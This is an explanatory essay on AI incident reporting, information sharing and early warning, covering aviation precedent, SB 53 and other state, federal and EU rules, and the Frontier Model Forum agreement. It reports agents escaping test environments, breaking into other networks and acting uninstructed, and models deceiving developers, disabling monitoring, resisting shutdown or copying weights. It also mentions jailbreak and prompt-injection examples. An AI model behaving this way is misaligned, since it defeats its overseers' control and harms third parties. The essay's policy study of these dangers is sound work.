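# Information sharing, incident reporting and early warning for advanced AI

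## How sharing, reporting and warning are meant to prevent harm

Information sharing, incident reporting and early warning pass knowledge about a danger from people who have encountered it to people who can still act on it. Airlines, nuclear operators, hospitals and network defenders all have some version of these practices, and governments, researchers and AI companies are now working out how they would apply to advanced AI. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit set to prevent harm. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. An early warning is notice of a danger while there is still time to reduce the harm, and it can come before anything has gone wrong.

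To show why sharing, reporting and warning matter, people in aviation cite a 1974 crash near Washington. On 1 December, Trans World Airlines Flight 514, a Boeing 727, diverted to Dulles airport because of high crosswinds at Washington National. A controller cleared it for its approach about 44 nautical miles out without giving an altitude. The captain took the clearance as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, an altitude meant for a stretch much closer to the runway. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board. The official investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), found that about six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach without crashing.

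After landing, that crew looked at the chart again and saw their mistake. They reported it through an anonymous programme that their airline, identified as United in NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), had started in January 1974. The airline investigated and contacted the Dulles tower of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. The airline's representative came away believing that controllers would in future give the clearance at about 30 nautical miles and watch flights on radar when they had time. Several of the airline's pilots also read the chart correctly when asked. The airline therefore decided that it had no recommendation to make to the FAA. It sent a reminder to its own crews, but there was no accepted way to get it to crews at other airlines.

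The FAA had also been warned about the problem years before TWA Flight 514 crashed in 1974. The US Air Force questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967, and the FAA answered that it would require controllers to include altitude information in approach clearances, but the change it then made did not require this. In July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the FAA and called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA sent controllers a notice about the misunderstanding that December but cancelled it the following June. By 1974 its handbook had a rule that protected only "radar arrivals", a term it had not defined, and the controllers did not count Flight 514 as one. After the crash the FAA did provide for altitude restrictions on approaches of this kind, as Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’* recounts. This was much the same remedy it had promised the Air Force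 in 1967. The disaster also led to the confidential reporting system that NASA runs for US aviation.

### From event to prevented harm

A report can prevent harm only if someone notices the event and reports it, the recipient understands that it points to a danger beyond the single case, someone then warns the people exposed, and they act in time. United's crew noticed the event and reported it. The airline recognized the danger to its own pilots but did not conclude that the whole system needed to change. The FAA had the older complaints and did not act on them adequately.

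Here is an invented example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that someone notices a dangerous event, a 0.6 chance that a person who notices it reports it, a 0.7 chance that the recipient understands the report, and a 0.5 chance that a warning goes out and somebody acts on it in time. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance that the whole chain holds is

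0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.168, or about 0.17.

Now suppose a new law raises reporting from 0.6 to 0.9. The result is 0.25. If the same effort had raised action from 0.5 to 0.9 instead, the result would have been 0.30. Even if every noticed event were reported, the result would be only 0.28, because the other steps limit how much better reporting can help.

Reporting may still be a better use of money than response, because it may be much cheaper to improve, and a regulator can order a company to file a form more easily than it can order anyone to draw the right conclusion from it. But the steps affect one another. If a broader duty to report brings in so many reports that the chance of understanding any one of them drops from 0.7 to 0.45, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.16, slightly lower than before the law.

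With the original figures, five separate near misses of the same kind would give a 0.60 chance that at least one leads to action, which is a strong argument for collecting near misses. But this calculation assumes the five are independent, and the warnings before Flight 514 were not. Two of them went to the same agency about the same procedures, and the agency's response fell short both times. When every report has to pass through the same weak point, more reports help much less than this calculation implies.

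In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) treat reporting as the first of several steps. Investigation, classification and analysis follow, and then someone has to design a fix, put it in place and monitor whether it works. They judge that this cycle is not yet mature in AI, where researchers have no agreed way to classify or investigate incidents.

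### Sharing, reporting and response

People use "reporting" loosely for several different activities. The most useful attempt to separate them comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them like this:

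| | Timing | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing | Many ways, among companies, researchers and governments | Collective learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set period | One way, usually from company to authority | Awareness and oversight |
| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | Depends on the case | Containing the damage and repairing it |

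A company shares information when it tells its competitors about a new way of tricking models into ignoring their safeguards. It reports an incident when it notifies a government office that one of its systems has caused serious harm. It responds to an incident when its engineers shut the system down and trace what it touched. The Forum argues that a mechanism built for one of these jobs tends to do another badly. For example, a government office set up to receive reports has no staff whose job is to stop an attack in progress.

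The table has no row for early warning because whether a report counts as one depends on when it arrives and who receives it. A report can come too late to help the people already hurt and still be an early warning for everyone else. United's crew wrote up their near miss after it was over, but their report would have given TWA about six weeks' notice.

The Forum also argues that near misses and other weak signals belong mostly in voluntary channels, because a broad legal duty would make serious cases harder to spot and make companies wary of sharing anything that might count as reportable. That may be right, but the Forum's members are the companies that such a duty would bind. Wei and Heim find that near-miss systems elsewhere tend to be voluntary but need not be, and that near misses and harmful events often go through the same system. They find wide agreement on a narrower point, that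 nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

### Choices in building a reporting system

Most of the design choices follow from the system's purpose. A system can aim at learning, so that others avoid the same failure, or at accountability, so that whoever caused the harm answers for it. Wei and Heim, who compared nine US industries from dams to pesticides, find that few systems pursue both, because an engineer who expects a fine will not write a candid account. They suggest running separate systems for the two aims.

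The designers of a reporting system have to decide who reports to whom. Reports might come from employees, companies, users or victims, who know different things. People also tend to complain to whoever they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. If users of AI behave similarly, a government hotline on its own will miss most of what they see. A regulator that receives reports can force a company to fix the problem, but it may scare off candid reporters and may not welcome reports that reflect badly on itself. The complaints that reached the FAA before 1974, for example, were about the FAA's own procedures. An agency with no power to punish can win trust more easily, but it has less ability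 to make companies act.

Legal duties to report mostly cover grave events such as deaths and serious injuries, and voluntary systems collect the rest. A duty needs a clear reporting threshold, the legal line above which a company must report, because a vague one makes evasion easier. When US car-safety rules left it unclear which documents about defects manufacturers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that the problems were related to safety. One of them later recalled cars for those same problems. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies must finish analysing the causes first. Requiring a brief notice soon after discovery and the details later seems to address most of that concern.

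Reporters can give their names openly, give them in confidence to the recipient alone, or stay fully anonymous. Witnesses at the NTSB hearing on Flight 514 said that people had kept unsafe conditions to themselves because they feared punishment, and asked for a reporting system with immunity. Full anonymity, however, prevents investigators from calling the reporter back to ask what happened next. Companies filing under a legal duty normally identify themselves, sometimes in confidence.

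An incident reporting system can collect only incidents that caused harm, or near misses as well. The main argument for including near misses is that there are many more of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, so a system limited to major harm would have very few cases to learn from. But a system that asks for everything will also receive many reports that are just complaints about the product.

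Finally, the recipient of a report might pass the lesson on to others, publish it, audit the company or impose a penalty. It might only forward the report, but even that can be useful. The US Coast Guard, for example, runs a single contact point that takes reports of everything from chemical spills to railway accidents and routes each to the responsible agency. Wei and Heim compare ways to build a system once someone has decided to have one, and do not try to establish whether the benefits of any of these arrangements would outweigh the drawbacks for AI.

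### What counts as a control incident

Any threshold needs a definition of the event, and the US government offered one for AI agents in October 2026. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal, often with little supervision. The definition appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure (CISA). "Super intelligence" in the title means AI and does not imply ability beyond the human level. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the wording to a recent executive order that told federal agencies to use the term in official communications.

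Under the agencies' definition, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor any attacker directed. The actions must also compromise the policies, controls or security measures, stated or implied, that the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. Harm to outsiders is not required, so an agent that breaks out of its test environment but touches only the company's own machines can still have caused a control incident. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

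US law already defines a cybersecurity incident, roughly as an event that endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that violates security rules. The agencies say that a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident. An event can be both, as when an agent, unprompted, breaks into another company's network. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission may cause a control incident without a cyberattack. A thief who copies a model's files causes only a cybersecurity incident.

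The definition depends mainly on the word "uninstructed". An attacker can hide commands in a web page that an agent reads (a prompt injection) or tamper with a model so that it misbehaves on cue (a backdoor). The agencies count the resulting actions as instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reduces the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. An executive of the security company Mitiga objects, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that this leaves a blind spot for the organisations affected. His objection is fair as far as victims are concerned, because the damage looks the same to them either way. The distinction still matters for learning, because an agent that obeyed a hidden command needs a different repair from one that left its limits unprompted. But in the first hours an operator may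 not know which happened, and a rule that made the duty to report depend on the answer would give the operator a reason to wait.

A control incident is also much smaller than "loss of control", which *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. An agent can break an important rule and still be easy to switch off. One reason to record control incidents is the hope that they resemble loss of control closely enough to help people understand it.

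### Where the views divide

Hardly anyone argues that AI companies should keep dangers secret, but people disagree about the effects of disclosing them. One disagreement is over whether reports reduce harm at all, which is hard to measure. Reports can rise because there is more danger or because incidents are being reported more openly. Calculating an incident rate also requires exposure data, meaning figures on how much people use a system.

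People also disagree about what makes organisations report. Supporters of mandatory reporting doubt that a company will volunteer its most embarrassing failures while its rivals stay quiet. Supporters of voluntary schemes expect that a legal duty would lead to reports drafted by lawyers that contain little detail. They would rather offer a safe harbour, a rule that limits penalties for those who report in good faith. Under either approach, warnings prevent harm only if someone acts on them, and the seven years between the Air Force's complaint and the crash are a reason not to assume that someone will.

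AI may also be too different for any of this experience to carry over. Wei and Heim point to fierce competition between developers, harms that spread across many sectors at once, and probabilistic failures that developers can't patch the way they patch ordinary software. Every crew used the same approach chart for Dulles, so one crew's mistake was good evidence of the mistake the next crew might make. Nobody yet knows how far one AI model's failures are evidence about the failures of another company's model.

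## The case for compulsory incident reporting

Finding out whether different companies' models fail in the same ways requires records from more than one company. Supporters of compulsory reporting think that only a legal duty will produce them. When a model deceives its testers or gets into a system that is off limits, often only the developer's staff can work out what happened, because they hold the logs and can run the model again to see whether it repeats the behaviour. But even a company that cares about safety may keep quiet, because it could lose customers and face lawsuits if it disclosed the incident, while much of the benefit would go to its rivals and the public.

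A partial record can also mislead. Suppose two companies each have 20 serious incidents in a year, but one discloses ten and the other discloses only two. The second company would look five times as safe on the public record. Wei and Heim note that people use incident records to judge whether safeguards work and to price insurance, so the second company might also pay lower premiums. If both companies had to report every incident above the same threshold, their counts would at least be comparable.

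Recent incidents give this argument some support. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, examines how people found out about that year's incidents involving AI agents, including the July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public learned of these incidents from independent researchers, the AI companies' announcements, the victims and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, and Kara infers that those laws have important gaps. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because official reports are usually confidential and the public would not see them.

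Most US disclosure law concerns matters other than AI incidents. CNA explained in September 2026 that listed companies must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and that all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. A developer that finds alarming behaviour while testing a model, with no leak and no effect on investors or consumers, may have no clear duty to tell the public.

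### The reasoning behind California's law

California was the first US state to write a reporting duty for the most advanced AI models into law, and its reasoning has since spread to New York and Illinois. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic leaders for advice on governing AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) summed up the resulting principles as "trust but verify". They argued that even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent every serious harm, so the state needed a way to learn of harms once the models were in use. Existing regulators might then be able to deal with many of the problems without new powers over AI.

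The report took no position on any bill, but the legislature's findings in SB 53, the law that followed, are more direct. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), although the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The legislature concluded that reporting had to be "mandatory, standardized, and objective".

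*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If governments regulate AI too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed to serious danger. The law is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the earlier California report, so this account of the law's logic comes from people close to it.

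In Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who advised on the California report, considers testing before release important but insufficient. He wants lawmakers to pair it with reports of what goes wrong afterwards. Such reports are needed mainly because tests don't catch everything.

### What SB 53 covers

SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. These "frontier developers" must report every "critical safety incident" involving such a model. The term covers four kinds of event:

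- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or altering or copying them, if someone is killed or physically hurt as a result;
- harm that occurs because a catastrophic risk has become reality;
- a developer losing control of a frontier model, if this kills or injures somebody;
- a model deceiving its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" placed on it, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

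The last of these excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

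Here is how the definition seems to apply to some invented events. The state could read parts of the wording differently.

| Event | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| The developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is injured as a result | Yes |
| An unsupervised model carries out a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage to property | Yes |
| A thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt | No |
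| A model deceives its developer in a test built to provoke deception | No |
| A model secretly switches off its monitoring during ordinary work inside the company | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| An agent breaks into another company's network, does $10 million of damage and injures nobody | Only if it also deceived its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

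The definition leaves out most of what US agencies call control incidents, which need not harm anyone. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, as GovAI notes. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt, and it requires a judgement that the behaviour demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and it has the most to lose from finding such a risk.

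An earlier version of the bill was broader. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists amendments that restricted some categories of incident to events that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Some of the broader wording remains in the Act's whistleblower provisions, whose definition of an incident includes a theft of weights that only damages property, but that definition does not apply to the developer's duty to report.

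A narrow definition with a threshold of bodily injury makes it easier for companies to tell whether they must report an incident, and is unlikely to overwhelm a small state office with reports. But it also makes SB 53 much more useful for reporting disasters after they happen than for early warning.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, so a company that overlooks an incident for six months can still report on time. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The first report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and a note on whether the company was using the model internally, and the developer can amend it later.

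Members of the public can also report incidents, through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES or the state attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security. The public will see only an annual summary without names, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Act does not require Cal OES to share useful lessons with other developers.

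Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. This gives officials some information about models that the public cannot yet use, even when no incident has occurred.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York at first chose a wider definition. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original act counted as a reportable "safety incident" events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request, or somebody gaining unauthorised access to its weights. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendment in March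 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the wider definition with California's four categories, almost word for word, but keeps New York's 72-hour deadline.

The two states also start the reporting period at different points. In New York, the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to establish a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore cannot postpone the deadline by leaving its internal review unfinished. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and large developers will pay for that office. The office can also make rules and consider further reporting requirements, including for information gathered after an incident. It can therefore ask for more information without new legislation, though it is unclear how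 far it could broaden a definition that legislators deliberately narrowed.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The act also uses California's definition, and it requires a report within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, Springfield Business Journal reported.

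| | Who receives the report | Ordinary deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from reasonable belief | $3 million per violation |

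The Illinois penalty comes from a summary in Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states require developers to report imminent danger to life within 24 hours, and all three exempt incident reports from public records requests. In California and New York, the penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report, but these Acts set no fine if it doesn't.

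The European Union's AI Act separately requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" (broadly the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detailed deadlines. A single death or serious damage to property can be enough to require a report, which is generally a lower threshold than California's. The Act also requires incident reporting for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. But GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an outside investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

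### The bills in Congress

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required AI developers to report to the US federal government, mostly on training plans and safety test results. It applied to models above the same 10²⁶ threshold that the states later used, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, argues in his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the country has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with advanced AI.

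His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would cover events at a much earlier stage than the state laws do. A developer would have seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce once it knew, or reasonably believed, that a model had tried to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to a system. It would have to report these attempts even if they caused no harm. It would also have to report credible attempts to steal a model's weights and a model's own attempts to copy them out. Some dangerous capabilities, including help with cyberattacks or weapons and an unprompted ability to speed up AI research, would have to be reported when they could pose serious risks to national security or public safety.

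The Commerce Department would set a shorter deadline for developers to report an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The department would have 48 hours after receiving such a report to inform congressional leaders and the chairs of relevant committees, and 30 days for other reports. It would also decide, within 180 days of the bill becoming law, which models and companies to cover. A violation could cost up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offence.

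Moran combines this duty with strong legal protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence in court against the developer that filed it, and no government could use its contents to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still use the information to prevent a danger to the public and to enforce the reporting duty. A court could also hold the developer liable for the underlying event on evidence obtained independently. The protection is meant to remove a company's reasons for writing as little as possible, but it might also limit what a regulator can do about a bad practice it learns of mainly from reports. That limit would depend largely on how broadly courts read the exception for preventing a danger.

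The bill's wording on oversight is broad. It covers behaviour "expressing that the model is attempting to" circumvent safeguards and does not require the attempt to be serious. A company running many agents might find small examples every day, so under a literal reading the Commerce Department could receive many minor reports. The department's guidelines could fix this, because the bill directs it to minimise undue burden and clearly describe what companies must report.

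LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists the latest action on the bill, H.R. 9477, as its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June 2026. It lists no amendments.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte of California introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, is a wider plan for federal oversight of advanced AI. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under an earlier bill. Three of the four triggers for reporting could be met without any harm. The act would also create a public register of large frontier developers and have Congress's audit office report each year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they check. Neither bill had become law by mid-September.

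Federal reporting could also change how the state laws work in practice. All three states let a developer meet its reporting duty by complying with a federal law or guidance document the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. New York would still require copies of the reports at the same time, and Illinois would accept only a federal scheme that included independent audits.

### Near misses and internal use

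Many supporters of a legal duty agree that thresholds based on harm miss the early signals. A rule that covered only deaths and injuries would not have required anyone to report the United crew's descent near Dulles in 1974, because the aircraft landed safely. These supporters want a broader threshold. GovAI recommends including near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Internal use matters because a developer may use a powerful model for months before releasing it. SB 53 does not exclude internal use, but an internal failure still has to meet one of its four definitions.

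Moran's bill counts an event as a near miss only if serious harm was reasonably likely and something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards, such as luck or an outsider's action, prevented it. If an agent fails to corrupt a hospital's records only because the hospital happens to be offline that night, the developer would have to report a near miss under this clause. If the developer's own monitoring stops the agent at the last minute, it would not, although the bill's provision on evading oversight might still apply. The rationale is that working safeguards are no cause for alarm, but a regulator would also want to know when only the last safeguard worked.

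In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) of Apollo Research proposes a different approach to early signals. A company would have to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would then count as an incident.

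For example, a company might claim that its model cannot help someone with technical skills but no security expertise find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. If a researcher later showed that it could, the company would have to tell a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest, even if no attack had occurred. The agency could coordinate emergency measures to contain the danger, examine the model to find the cause, and then require every relevant developer to make improvements. Ortega takes these powers from US practice in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. The argument for using those industries as templates is that advanced AI may soon be able to cause deaths on a similar scale. That is a good reason to take reporting seriously, but it does not show that the same procedures would find the causes of an AI failure.

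Ortega's definition avoids the need to list every possible danger in advance and makes clear to a developer why an event matters. Its weakness is that the developer writes the claims, so a company that promised little or wrote vaguely would have fewer incidents to report than one that made precise claims and tested them. The agency would probably have to review each case before release, which is a much larger job than receiving reports. Ortega limits the main proposal to publicly released models but suggests that companies could write similar cases for internal use.

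Under any of these plans, an earlier threshold would give officials more reports to read. One possible compromise is to require a brief notice of most near misses and a full account of only the worst. Officials could then keep a record of patterns without investigating every case, but the notices would have to be consistent enough to compare.

### Enforcement and follow-up

A duty to report is hard to enforce when the regulator does not know which incidents have gone unreported. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes this criticism in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so it will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for the companies it applies to. It is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a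 developer just above the $500 million threshold, and far less for the largest. A company that considered only the fine might risk not reporting, although the embarrassment of getting caught could do it much more harm.

SB 53 makes it easier for insiders to speak up. If an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law and tells the authorities, the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The audit covers the company's safety framework and public disclosures, and the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical incidents. But the Illinois Act does not directly require the auditor to check whether the company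 reported every incident it should have.

GovAI's remaining recommendations deal mostly with what happens after a failure is discovered. It calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and for rules on which data developers must preserve, since investigators can do little without logs. It also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it, because the victim of an attack may otherwise not know which company to contact. It would test safe harbours for early reporters to encourage candour. Finally, developers would have to plan how to fix their failures, someone would check that they did, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry.

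Compulsory incident reporting needs people in government who can understand the reports. Shaffer Shane, writing for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends building that capacity inside the UK's technology department, possibly starting with a pilot database of AI incidents. The database would first cover the most urgent gap in existing reporting and could eventually collect AI reports from all UK regulators. Officials would practise on a small number of cases before a larger system depended on them.

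Nearly all of these duties fall on companies. California's emergency office must review the reports developers file, but SB 53 does not require it to act on a warning or explain why it did not act.

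## The case for voluntary sharing with legal protection

Most of the people best placed to act on a warning about an AI model work for companies that build such models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) observes that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI, while the government is trying to catch up. CNAS treats this as a problem to fix, but supporters of voluntary sharing see it as a reason to send warnings directly to engineers at other developers, with enough detail for them to check their own models.

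A detailed account of a failure has to include the embarrassing parts. An engineer might write that a monitor raised an alert on Tuesday, that the team took it for a false alarm, and that the agent kept running until Friday. Other developers could learn from this that their own staff may be dismissing real alerts, but a lawyer suing the company could use it to show that the company ignored a warning. An engineer who expects the account to be used in court will be tempted to write only that the team found an anomaly and resolved it.

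Near misses are harder to bring to light than incidents that cause damage. If an agent damages another company's systems, that company may find out, so the developer can't count on keeping the incident secret. A near miss usually has no victim, and perhaps only five people know about it, so any record of it depends on whether they are willing to talk.

Suppose, for illustration, that reporting a near miss would save other developers a total of $10 million but carries a 2% chance of a lawsuit that costs the reporting developer $100 million. The reporting developer's expected loss is $2 million, and it receives none of the $10 million. If a safe harbour cut the chance to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to $100,000, which a company might accept in return for similar reports from its rivals. A legal duty to report is meant to make silence expensive instead. But even if California's law covered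 near misses, a $1 million fine and a 10% chance of getting caught would make the expected fine for silence only $100,000, far less than the $2 million expected cost of reporting without a safe harbour.

The legal risk is real, though nobody has measured it. According to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026), Florida's attorney general cited the Hugging Face break-in when he asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the Justice Department announced a task force in November to organise its criminal and civil enforcement on AI. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary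 commitments, and to check that these match what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. None of this shows that a company has kept a near miss to itself for fear of a lawsuit. Florida might also have learned of the Hugging Face break-in without OpenAI's help, since the attack was on another company.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement, which the Forum calls the first of its kind. Competitors who exchange information risk violating antitrust law, which forbids collusion, and exposing trade secrets. The Forum developed legal and technical arrangements to deal with both problems. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories of information that members can share. The examples in the table are invented.

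| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, including jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) | A prompt in a rare language gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent |
| Threats | Attempts to gain access to frontier models or tamper with them, and the people behind those attempts | Fake job applicants try to reach a company's model weights |
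| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks or acting autonomously | A new model breaks into a realistic test network without help |

The agreement also limits how recipients can use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. A company that learned of the rare-language jailbreak could add it to its tests, train its model to refuse such requests or adjust its filters, but it could not use the information just to make its model more capable.

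The Forum's brief of May 2026 does not specify who at a company decides to share information, whether every member receives it, whether the Forum's staff see it, or how long the process takes. Speed matters because a jailbreak report that reaches the other five companies in a day is much more useful than one that reaches them after three months of legal review.

The Forum issued a progress update on its sharing in February 2026. In the May brief, it called the first year's results promising and wrote that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" and helped it develop practical resources against misuse. That may well be true, but the brief gives no example of an improvement and no count of the items shared. Outsiders cannot tell from the brief whether all six companies contribute or some mostly receive information.

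An outsider also cannot tell from it whether members shared the most important warnings. Autonomy and offensive cyber skills both fall under "capabilities of concern", and the agreement was more than 15 months old when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If another member had already seen its agents try to leave a test environment, that was the kind of information members had agreed to share. Perhaps someone did share it and the warning didn't help, or perhaps nobody had anything to share. The two cases would need quite different fixes.

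Some of this secrecy is necessary, because attackers could use a published jailbreak. But the Forum could publish summary figures without helping them, including the number of items in each category, the number of members that contributed and the typical time from discovery to sharing.

The Forum is also limited by its membership. Its six companies do not include xAI, Hugging Face or any Chinese developer. The Forum is working to bring in other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments. A larger group would spread warnings further, but members would have to trust more rivals with information about their worst failures.

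### The federal practices of October 2026

The US government has also asked developers to volunteer information to officials. NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices on 16 October 2026, the last three of which deal with reporting. National Law Review describes those three in some detail.

Suppose an agent in training escapes from its test environment, breaks into a university's server and uses it to reach a bank. Under the eighth practice, the developer would notify the university as well as the bank, even though the agent was only passing through the university's server. It would give timelines and transcripts to the people responding to the break-in. It would also share the lessons with others in the supply chain, such as the companies that run its evaluations or provide its computers.

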